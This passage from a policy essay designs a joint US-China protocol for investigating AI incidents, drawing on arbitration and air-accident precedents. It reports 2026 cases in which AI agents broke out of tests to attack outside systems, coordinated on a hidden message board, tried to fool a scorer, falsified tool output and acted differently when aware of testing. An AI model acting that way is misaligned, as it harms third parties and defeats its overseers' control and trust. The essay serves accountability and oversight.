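A less revealing method is for B's experts to write the questions and watch A's staff run them. However, A can miss things even when it is trying to be thorough. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The AI agents it used for the search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the missing set while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and then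 found a fourth incident in August. B's experts should therefore see the search terms, the number of files searched and the number left out, and be able to have the search rerun with their own terms.

### How ready the technical methods are

Secure hardware could in principle spare both sides these compromises. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a chip that runs only the program both sides have approved. A could load its model and B could load its test, and neither would see the other's. The chip can also sign a fingerprint of the weights it has loaded, which B could compare with the fingerprint from the incident.

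In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated this use of enclaves as moderately feasible and one to four years away. At the time, Nvidia's version worked on only one chip, while the largest models need several. Nvidia had also not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks, which is a serious weakness if the chip sits in a building that A controls. Even with better enclaves, Chinese and American officials may not trust ones made in the other's country.

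More recent methods are meant to prove that a particular model produced a particular output without repeating the whole calculation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the company records intermediate results as the model runs, and a checker recomputes one block of the model inside an enclave to see whether they match. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test that checks randomly chosen paths through the model's network. The test always distinguished models that behave very differently, and it detected two natural ways of forging a record. An incident inquiry would often have to distinguish last week's version of a model from this week's, which is presumably harder. Both methods depend on what the company supplies about the run, and the first requires it to have recorded the intermediate results at the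 time.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025) says the hardware methods could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Its assessments are listed below with the earlier ones and the newer tests.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025 | Newer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | High feasibility, under a year | Simple and with precedents, but people may lie successfully | Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers |
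| Secure enclaves and other chip features | Medium feasibility, one to four years | Unsolved problems and severe security challenges | *Trusting What You Cannot See*: recomputing one block at a time |
| Devices that monitor a chip's data traffic | One version could be ready for testing within two years | Technical, logistical and security problems | *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*: a design for a whole data centre's outside links |
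| Power sensors | Probably difficult against a determined state | Unsolved technical problems | Kimpson: all 188 hidden training episodes found, on one chip |
| Rerunning jobs in a data centre both sides trust | "A tall order" | Somebody still has to build the trusted clusters | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*: checks that need only part of the calculation |

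These ratings are for a harder task than a hospital inquiry. The 2025 paper deals with states that try to conceal the use of thousands of chips over several months, so its methods have to find unreported activity. After an incident, B already knows roughly when and where to look. The paper also suggests that only chip features and network devices might work for small deployments, and neither is ready. For the next few years, a protocol would have to rely mainly on people in supervised rooms, with technical checks where the company has already installed them.

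### When anyone can run the model

If the hospital's intruder used an openly released model, the developer would probably have no log of the run. Scher and Thiergart say that overseeing a model's use requires somebody to know where every copy is running, which would also be impossible. Whoever launched the agent may have retrained it first to remove its safeguards or improve its hacking.

Access to the model is no longer a problem because its weights have been released. B's experts can run white-box tests on them and compare the notes the intruder left behind with what the released version tends to write. A close match would suggest that the agent used that version, and a poor match could mean a retrained copy or a different model, but neither result would identify the person who ran the agent.

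The duty to provide evidence should therefore depend on where the machine that ran the agent was located. If a cloud provider in A rented out that machine, A would hand over the job records, the payment details and a copy of the disk, wherever the model came from. If the machine was in a third country, A and B could send that country a joint request, which it might find harder to ignore than a request from one of them. The developer's government would still provide evidence such as fingerprints of every released version of the model, the change log and a description of the safeguards.

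A case like this may end with no transcript. The protocol should state this in advance, because B might otherwise mistake a developer's truthful statement that it has no logs for a refusal to hand them over.

### Matching access to severity

Charnock and colleagues group their forms of access into three levels. The deepest might suit cases where a decision to release a model depends on the result. An incident protocol could similarly tie the level of access to the harm. The thresholds in the third tier below are only illustrative.

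| | Tier 1: reasonable suspicion | Tier 2: a death, or several hours without a critical service | Tier 3: ten or more deaths, or days without critical services in several places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Written answer, with a redacted list of the session's actions and times | The whole session in a reading room, with other customers hidden | Related sessions, and the account's other runs |
| Model | Exact version and settings | Supervised reruns of that version, and probability scores that the host calculates | White-box tests that the host runs under observation, and the records of recent training |
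| Compute and network records | Yes-or-no answers about named times and addresses | Job and connection records for the hours of the incident | Totals for the data centre, and a search for other copies |
| Where | By secure message | On the host's premises | On the host's premises, with secure hardware where both sides accept it |

The tiers should be upper limits. A Tier 3 inquiry would still begin with the written answer and go further only if a standard question remained open, as the chemical weapons inspectors do. The harm an agent causes is a poor guide to how hard its behaviour is to explain, and investigators might be able to explain a disaster from one line of a log. A harder case is an agent that did little damage but might contain a backdoor that only white-box tests would find, because under this schedule B could not demand those tests. A could still offer them, and might well want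 to if the same model ran in its own hospitals.

The pharmacy failure would fall into Tier 2. B's experts would read the session and watch the reruns at the developer's offices, and the weights would stay where they are. In return, B would have to give the same level of access, including the hospital's network logs, copies of the affected disks and enough detail about the network to build the replica.

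## Choosing investigators, setting deadlines and handling disagreement

The experts who read the transcript and watch the reruns will work for two governments that distrust each other, and they will probably disagree at some point. The protocol has to specify who they are, who leads them, how long they have and what they publish if they can't agree. Two useful models are the joint inquiry that Britain and Russia improvised in 1904, when they were close to war, and the standing rules that governments have had since 1951 for investigating air accidents.

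### Five admirals and a fishing fleet

On the night of 21–22 October 1904, a Russian squadron on its way to fight Japan met about thirty British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, the Russians mistook them for Japanese torpedo boats and fired for ten to twelve minutes. They killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one boat and sailed on. British Sea Fishing's *The Dogger Bank Incident* describes crowds protesting in Trafalgar Square and British warships shadowing the Russian fleet.

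About a week later, the British prime minister announced that Britain and Russia had agreed to an international commission. The ships involved would meanwhile wait at Vigo in Spain, according to a newspaper report of 29 October headed *The Crisis Over*. The Hague Convention of 1899 already provided for commissions of inquiry, but the parties had to negotiate the terms of each one. Britain and Russia signed the terms of theirs on 25 November, nearly five weeks after the firing.

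The UK Treaty Series' *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904) sets out how a joint commission would be chosen and run. Britain and Russia each appointed a senior naval officer, France and the United States each chose another, and the four were to pick a fifth. If they couldn't agree, the Emperor of Austria would choose. Britain and Russia also each sent a legal adviser, who had no vote, and an agent to represent their government. The commission decided by majority, all five members had to sign the report, and the two governments split the costs.

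The declaration gives the commission "questions of fact" to investigate, but under its second article the commission must also report who was responsible and how much blame anyone deserved. Both governments promised to supply evidence "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", so each could decide for itself how much was possible.

The commission met in Paris and finished by the end of February 1905. Choate (1905), in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*, forwarded its report from the American embassy in London. Much of the report reads like a modern accident investigation. A Russian supply ship had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish vessel, and radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. Admiral Rozhestvensky, the squadron's commander, calculated that these boats could reach him at about one in the morning. Around then his lookouts saw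 a green rocket, the trawlers' ordinary signal for which side to fish on, and then a vessel without lights. Another Russian division had passed the same trawlers earlier, put a searchlight on them and left them alone.

All five commissioners agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile and that Rozhestvensky had tried to stop his ships from firing at boats recognised as trawlers. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats, that opening fire was therefore not justifiable, and that Rozhestvensky was responsible. The Russian commissioner remained convinced that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent. A majority also considered the admiral's standing orders reasonable in wartime, which helped Russia. The commissioners could not determine why the ships had kept firing to port. They suggested, only as a supposition, that the first shots had been aimed at one of the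 squadron's own cruisers.

The report ends by stating that none of this discredited the admiral's military qualities or humanity. It did not order compensation, but Russia paid the British a sum usually given as about £65,000.

The governments succeeded without an agreed protocol, but they had advantages that the United States and China would lack. Nobody disputed who had fired, whereas much of the dispute in the hospital case is about who did it. The evidence also lasted, because sailors could still testify after five weeks of negotiation. A company that deletes its logs after thirty days would no longer have the logs of the incident by then.

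The commission's success isn't a good argument for asking an AI inquiry to assign blame, either. The most important question was whether there had been any torpedo boats, which is a matter of fact. Once the commission had answered it, anyone could work out who was at fault for the shooting.

The inquiry nearly caused a second crisis shortly before it ended. When a forecast of the findings leaked, the British public expected a verdict it would hate but felt bound to accept. *The North Sea Outrage* describes the situation as almost as dangerous as in the first days after the firing. According to the Manawatu Herald's *The Dogger Bank Outrage* (1905), The Times thought the rumours unfounded and did not print the alleged report of the fifth commissioner, Admiral Spaun. A protocol for AI incidents should require that drafts stay confidential and that the findings be published as soon as possible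 after the final decision.

### How air accident investigators divide the work

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments signed in Chicago in 1944, contains the rules for investigating air accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has revised the annex many times since its council adopted the first version in 1951. Under ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability.

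*ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international pilots' federation (IFALPA) and the airlines' association, summarises the current edition of the international standards for investigating aircraft accidents. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation and appoints an investigator-in-charge, though it can delegate the investigation to another country. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft each have the right to send an accredited representative, who can bring advisers. The investigating body must be independent of the aviation regulator, because a regulator that investigated accidents might have to examine its own decisions.

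For a high-profile accident, investigators should publish a preliminary report of established facts within 30 days. The final report should follow within 12 months if possible. If it takes longer, the lead country issues a public progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. The lead country sends a draft of the final report to the other participants, who have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. It should attach any comments it rejects to the report. The rules of Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, still set an older 60-day comment period. They also forbid its investigators to circulate another country's draft without that country's consent.

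Annex 13 also covers cases where the lead country neither investigates nor delegates. Another participant can then ask to take over, and should go ahead if it gets no answer within 30 days. There is no central referee, and ICAO normally stays out of investigations unless a government asks for its help, according to its *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

These rules can't stop a determined government from hiding evidence, as the Soviet Union did after shooting down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983. They mostly help governments that are willing to cooperate but might otherwise argue about procedure.

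### When the flight recorder is in the other country

In the hospital case, the accident happened in B and the manufacturer is in A, so Annex 13 would put B in charge. After a plane crash, the country in charge usually has both the wreckage and the flight recorders. Here B has the equivalent of the wreckage, but A's company holds the transcript, which is the closest thing to a flight recorder. B couldn't learn much alone, and few people in B would believe an investigation run by A.

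The simplest solution is to have two leads. Each government has legal powers only on its own territory, so B's lead would run the work at the hospital and A's lead would run the work at the developer. Each would be the other's accredited representative. If A ignored a valid request for 30 days, B could proceed with the evidence it had and publish the result. A would then lose the chance to comment on the draft, which gives even a reluctant government some reason to take part.

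The rule against blame would also need care. Air accident reports still list causes, and if one cause is "the filter was switched off", most readers will blame whoever switched it off. Safety recommendations make such findings easier to accept because both countries can use them. The team might advise the hospital to stop sharing passwords with its suppliers, and the developer to prevent its agents from using passwords they find. Annex 13 also restricts the use of certain investigation records for other purposes. The company in A would want similar protection because patients might sue it.

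Aviation investigators get a lot of practice, but the United States and China might go years without a joint AI inquiry. Their teams should therefore rehearse on an old or invented case every year. The standing dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose would be a good place for these rehearsals.

### Three ways to build the panel

The most acceptable panel would have equal numbers of experts from each state and no other members. Neither government could be outvoted, and any finding would carry weight in both countries because each country's own experts had signed it. However, either side could block any sentence it disliked.

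A neutral chair with a casting vote would prevent deadlock, just as the fifth admiral could have broken a tie among the other four. But both governments refused to let an outside tribunal settle disputes under the nuclear notification convention, so they would be unlikely to let a neutral chair decide whether an American company's model had broken into a Chinese hospital. Neutral countries are also hard to find, since many depend on American or Chinese models. France had ties to both sides in 1904, since it was Russia's ally and had settled its main colonial disputes with Britain that April. A chair whom both sides have some reason to trust may therefore be more realistic than one with no ties to either.

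The third design is to run two inquiries in parallel on the same data. Each team would analyse identical copies of the evidence, write its answers to the standard questions and deposit their fingerprints before seeing the other team's. Suppose each team answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They would both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree in 82% of cases. When they agreed, they would almost always be right:

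0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99

That is a large improvement on a single team, but a forged log could still mislead both at once. Honest teams would also disagree quite often. With four factual questions, the chance that they agree on all of them is

0.82⁴ ≈ 0.45

So even two competent teams with nothing to hide would have something to argue about in more than half of their inquiries.

It seems best for the teams to work in parallel first and then meet as a two-sided panel, under a non-voting chair from a third country. The chair would track the deadlines, hold the sealed answers, and record which evidence each side requested and didn't get. The chair's appointment should last until the final report, so that neither government can end an inquiry by refusing to extend it, as Russia did when it vetoed the renewal of the joint chemical weapons inquiry in Syria in 2017.

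### Naming the people in advance

Each government should give the other a roster of perhaps twenty experts before any incident. The teams would need people who understand AI models, network forensics and the damaged system (hospital software, in this case), as well as interpreters who know the technical vocabulary in both languages. A government could object to a name when it receives the roster, but not after an incident. The Chemical Weapons Convention has much the same rule for its inspectors. Naming experts early also allows time for visas and background checks.

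Some candidates already know one another. The contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include staff of Alibaba, the Shanghai AI Lab, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. This contact is a useful start, although investigating a company from one's own country is much harder than contributing to a shared document. Singapore's institute could also host meetings or suggest a chair.

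Some of the most suitable investigators work for organizations that the other government has blacklisted or would distrust. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025, as Asia Society notes. Excluding everyone with a blacklisted employer would rule out some good Chinese evaluators. America's National Security Agency has the expertise, but B would assume that anyone it sent was there to spy. Both governments should keep intelligence officers off their rosters, though neither could be sure that the other had done so.

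The developer's staff should take part as advisers, as aircraft manufacturers' engineers do in crash investigations. They know how to restart the model, where the logs are and what an obscure error code means. But they are witnesses, and their employer has money and reputation at stake, so they shouldn't sign the findings. The same goes for the staff of the hospital and the cloud provider. People who work for the developer's competitors should not be allowed in the reading room.

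### Which agencies could lead

For the American end of the alert line, Elmgren and Koh suggest an AI equivalent of the nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange notifications with other governments. It could have a director from the State Department, which already runs the American end of those centres, and a deputy from CAISI, which has agreements to test leading American models before release. In China, the foreign ministry is the natural diplomatic counterpart, but it lacks technical expertise. They would also consider letting the Cyberspace Administration lead, because it has that expertise and is close to the top leadership.

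An investigation needs more independence than an alert line does. The Cyberspace Administration oversees the security assessments of Chinese models before release. If one of those models hacked an American hospital, the agency might have to investigate whether its own assessment had failed, a conflict of interest that Annex 13 is meant to prevent.

CAISI doesn't license models, but it depends on voluntary agreements with the companies it would be investigating. It is also exposed to political pressure. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job in April 2026 because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations. If CAISI can't publish ordinary test results, it might also struggle to publish findings that embarrass an American company.

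China doesn't have a close equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions that doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. One of those members, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, could provide the technical lead while the Cyberspace Administration used its legal powers to obtain the records.

For now, the officials who negotiate trade also handle the AI talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, spoke with Treasury Secretary Bessent and the US Trade Representative by video on 6 November. China expressed serious concern on the call about recent American trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026).

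Officials at this level can get a stalled request moving, which a laboratory director can't. But they are also bargaining over tariffs and chips, and might be tempted to bargain over a finding. The protocol could let them enforce deadlines but bar them from choosing investigators or editing reports. The State Department and China's foreign ministry would pass messages and arrange visits, and the two technical leads would run the inquiry.

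### Laws that could keep investigators out

Under American export controls, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. In June 2026, according to Asia Society, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Under such an order, a Chinese investigator would need special permission even to send the model a prompt. An ordinary licence application can take up to 90 days. The controls generally don't cover published technology, so openly released weights are easier to share with foreign investigators.

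Negotiators might find it hard to get an exemption. The September talks on the alert system left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved at the Shenzhen summit in November, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Letting six named people read one transcript is very different from selling advanced chips, but critics in Washington may not accept the distinction. Asia Society notes that when Chinese researchers say safety assessments require access to the models, Washington can easily take this as a demand for American technology.

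In China, Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan. The Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban. It is unclear whether a joint inquiry would count as a foreign law enforcement body, but a cautious company lawyer would assume that it did. However, Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties and agreements or on the basis of reciprocity. A binding protocol might therefore provide a legal way to share data that an informal understanding would not.

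If the hospital were in China, sending its logs abroad might also require a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration. That can take 45 working days, or about nine weeks.

Both governments should therefore grant permission before an incident. Each could issue a standing authorisation for the people on the rosters to examine only listed types of record, in supervised rooms. It would take effect when an inquiry opened and expire when the inquiry closed, which should reassure officials who fear granting permanent access. Most evidence could stay in the country where it is, with only findings and fingerprints crossing the border.

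The protocol should also protect experts from both countries from prosecution for work within the terms of reference. A Chinese engineer who explained a Chinese company's log to American colleagues might worry about secrecy laws at home, and an American might worry about export rules.

### From hour 24 to month 12

The timetable below is illustrative. It counts from the alert because B may take weeks to discover that an AI agent was involved.

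| Time after the alert | What happens |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | A acknowledges the alert, and both sides name their leads and confirm the preservation notices |
| 72 hours | A sends the developer's first account, including any assumed cause |
| Day 10 | A answers B's written request for clarification, if B sent it with the alert |
| Day 15 | If the answer is inadequate and the harm passes the agreed minimum, the teams convene and the standing authorisations take effect |
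| Day 45 | The teams publish a preliminary report on times, model versions, records examined and records missing |
| Month 3 | The teams exchange their sealed answers to the standard questions |
| Month 5 | Both governments receive the draft report and have 30 days to comment, or 60 on request |
| Month 8 | The teams publish the final report, with rejected comments attached |
| Month 12 | If they have not finished, they publish what they have agreed and each side's separate opinion |

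Air accident investigators have 30 days to produce a preliminary report. These teams would have the same, because the written exchange takes up the first fifteen days. The remaining deadlines are closer to guesses. The Dogger Bank commission reported three months after Britain and Russia signed its terms, but it did not have to read transcripts of several million tokens, as these teams would.

B's leaders won't wait eight months to decide whether to retaliate, so the 72-hour account and the preliminary report will probably influence them more than anything later. The teams should put their best people on those two documents first. An early finding that the agent started with an accounting job, for example, could matter more in the second month than a complete explanation in the eighth.

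### What to do when the experts disagree

Either lead should be able to start the dispute procedure at any time by putting the disagreement in writing. Waiting for the draft would waste months. The procedure would have three steps:

1. Within two weeks, the teams repeat the disputed test together.
2. If they still disagree, a neutral laboratory has six weeks to answer one written question.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter, the teams publish the facts they agree on, with separate opinions on the rest.

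Repeating the test will resolve some disputes that are really just noise. Suppose each team reruns the hospital agent ten times. A's team sees no break-ins and B's team sees three. This looks like a serious conflict, but if the agent behaves identically in both places, the chance that all three break-ins land in B's batch is

10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 0.11

The probability of this gap arising by chance is about one in nine, so the teams should run more tests before accusing each other. If each team did a hundred reruns, and one saw the behaviour thirty times while the other never saw it, chance could not explain the gap. The setups would have to differ, and each team could run the other's setup to find the difference.

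The governments should agree in advance on a list of three laboratories. When a dispute arises, each government would strike one off, and if both struck the same one, they would draw lots between the other two. If A didn't want the weights to leave the country, the laboratory's staff could travel to A, though they would need the same authorisation as B's experts. The teams could also slip in a few transcripts that they had altered in known ways, to test whether the laboratory notices them. Laboratories that analyse samples for chemical weapons inspectors face similar checks. A laboratory could determine whether someone had edited a log, or how often a model strays, but not why somebody rented the account.

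There is precedent for letting investigators attach separate opinions to a joint report. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry*, the court has administered only five inter-state commissions of inquiry since 1899. One of them, in 1918, concerned a German submarine that had captured and sunk a steamship off Spain. The commission found that the submarine had captured the ship inside Spanish waters but sunk it outside them. The court's *The Steamship Tiger* records that all three members signed the report, including the German captain, who attached an opinion questioning whether Spain had proved the violation of its waters. Germany and Spain had promised beforehand to accept the result.

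The AI report should mark its answer to each question as agreed, disputed or undetermined, so that a dispute over one answer doesn't discredit the others. Dissenters should have to cite the records they rely on and explain what the other side has misread. The Dogger Bank report gives only the Russian commissioner's belief about hostile vessels, without evidence, so readers can't tell whether he had any.

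In the hospital case, the two teams might agree on the model version, the account, the command that shut down the pharmacy and the delivery document that led the agent there. They might still disagree about whether someone had deliberately planted an instruction in that document. Neither government should be able to withhold the agreed findings because others are disputed. Under Annex 13, if a report is overdue, a participating country can ask the lead country for permission to release its own statement of the safety issues, and should release it if the lead country doesn't reply within 30 days. The AI protocol could treat silence the same way.

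## A worked case: the July 2026 Hugging Face incident as if it had crossed a rival border

No two rival states have investigated an AI incident together, so drafters can only test their rules on a case between friendly parties. The best-documented one is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left an internal test and attacked the other company's systems. Both companies are American, and they cooperated as soon as they knew they were looking at the same event, but it took them nine days from the start of the attack to learn this.

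### How the facts came out

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 July until the company cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system ran from start to finish. By then the company had informed law enforcement and had a log of more than 17,000 events, but it didn't know which model had produced them. Its staff suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly released model without any. In fact, most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing with deliberately reduced safeguards.

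OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached its own data.

OpenAI's staff had already seen some warning signs. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside its research network on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal server the agents used. They took it offline, and the tests resumed two days later.

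The alert that finally led to the answer came on 19 July and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. At first nobody connected it with Hugging Face, but the next day the two companies compared evidence and made the link, which OpenAI announced on 21 July. It is hard to say when OpenAI would have noticed if the agents had become inactive after losing access to Hugging Face.

The first public explanation needed correcting. OpenAI's announcement (2026) referred to a "pre-release model", but a week later the company explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. Both companies also thought at first that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. These corrections did no harm between two friendly companies,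 but a hostile government might have treated each one as a lie.

### Three investigators and seven questions

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. OpenAI did not pay them. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, and OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day.

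The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last one. All seven are factual, and most would fit into a joint protocol's terms of reference with little change.

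The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, but no case of an agent doing so. Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool output, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

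The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check the new set for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts still had small gaps, some of which seem to have been caused by machine resets, and an unknown number apparently broke off early. As a result, the set contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

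### How independent the inquiry was

OpenAI was involved in almost every part of this work. It set the dates, supplied the transcripts and the model the investigators used to read them, and could remove from the report anything that was not already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, over three times as often as the company allowed in the published version. The investigators also used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

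The limits on scope are probably the most serious problem. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators said the window opened on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from that week in July. They had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's own investigation. The inquiry therefore didn't explain why the alerts of 27 June and 5 July led to nothing, which is one of the first things a rival government would ask. It also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether similar incidents had happened before.

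The investigators write that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

The investigators are less confident in these findings than they would be for a simpler incident, because they had to leave so much of the reading to AI agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an innocent-looking change to Hugging Face's code was malicious.

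On the other hand, OpenAI gave the investigators more data when they asked, and the investigators wrote their report without seeing the company's. They state on the first page that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. A joint protocol should require the same statement from its investigators, because readers can't judge a redaction without help from someone who has read the missing text.

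Developers might accept terms other than OpenAI's. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which concerns separate incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. These terms are a good starting point for drafters who want to know how much access a developer can tolerate.

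### Two accounts of one test

Two organisations separately studied another incident that month. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. In this test, an agent used fake identities to push malicious code into an open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

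On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. They agree on the main facts: AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and the developers' safeguards off, and Mythos 5 acted against real people. By then, each had also accepted part of the blame. AISI had said that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as faults in its models.

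AISI reported in August that the agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine of 43, or about 21%. Both are right, because AISI counted runs of all seven models it tested and Anthropic counted only those of Mythos 5. The tenth run with misbehavior was by GPT-5.6 Sol. Two hostile governments could argue for weeks over this difference, so a joint team should agree on what it is counting before it publishes any percentage.

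XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model, but they disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulations, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI (2026) also saw newer Claude models attack less, but those models mentioned more often that they were being tested, so either explanation could account for the drop.

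AISI's experiments also suggest that a joint team should be careful with a model's own explanations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. The sentence "these people are probably simulated" in a transcript from state A therefore wouldn't show that the agent meant no harm.

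This is the closest example of the parallel inquiries that a joint panel might run, and it went fairly well. But eWeek reports that Anthropic has since paused some external cyber evaluations and kept its latest model out of British pre-release testing. The incident may not be the only reason. Still, sharing evidence evidently doesn't guarantee closer cooperation, even between an American company and an allied government.

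### The same break-in between rivals

Schneier said in August that if the agents had run on a Chinese company's model, the break-in would have been an international crisis. Suppose the developer is in state A, the platform is in its rival, state B, and both governments have already signed the protocol. The table uses the real dates and the deadlines from the model timetable. It counts days from 16 July, when B would have sent its alert.

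| Date | What really happened | What the protocol would have added |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off | The platform copies its logs and deposits their fingerprints |
| 16 July, day 0 | Hugging Face announced the break-in, model unknown | B alerts A and lists the server names, addresses and times in its logs. A sends preservation notices to its developers |
| 17 July, day 1 | OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe | A acknowledges the alert and both sides name their leads |
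| 19 July, day 3 | OpenAI received an alert about its own network | A's first account is due |
| 20–21 July, days 4–5 | The companies made the link and OpenAI published it | A corrects its first account, if that was wrong |
| 26 July, day 10 | OpenAI was still investigating | A's answer to B's written request is due |
| 31 July, day 15 | The outside investigators finished their first visit | The joint teams convene, if the harm passes the minimum |
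| 26 August, day 41 | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports | The joint teams are still working |
| 30 August, day 45 | | The preliminary report is due |
| Mid-March 2027, month 8 | | The final report is due |

### What each government might have claimed by 18 July

By Saturday 18 July, B could have said truthfully that an AI system had broken into its best-known AI platform over a weekend, taking thousands of actions through many short-lived machines. Some of B's officials would probably have added that only a state could do this. A could have answered, also truthfully, that none of its companies had reported losing control of a model. B's own experts couldn't identify the model and thought it might be an openly released one, which anyone could have been running.

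A would even have had apparent evidence of innocence. The day before, the developer had asked the victim whether the developer's own data was safe, which a guilty company doesn't usually do. Three days later, B could have presented that message as an attempt to find out how much the victim knew.

A's denial would have been sincere and wrong, and when the truth came out on 21 July, many people in B would have concluded that A had lied until it was caught. The protocol can't give A's government information that the developer itself doesn't have, but it could require a narrower denial, listing which developers have searched their records, what they searched for and which haven't finished. A could correct a statement like "six of our eight largest developers have found nothing so far" much more easily than "it wasn't us".

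Even that statement would be hard to produce in 72 hours without good clues. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The company published the result in September, almost six weeks after it disclosed the first incidents.

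### What would have gone faster

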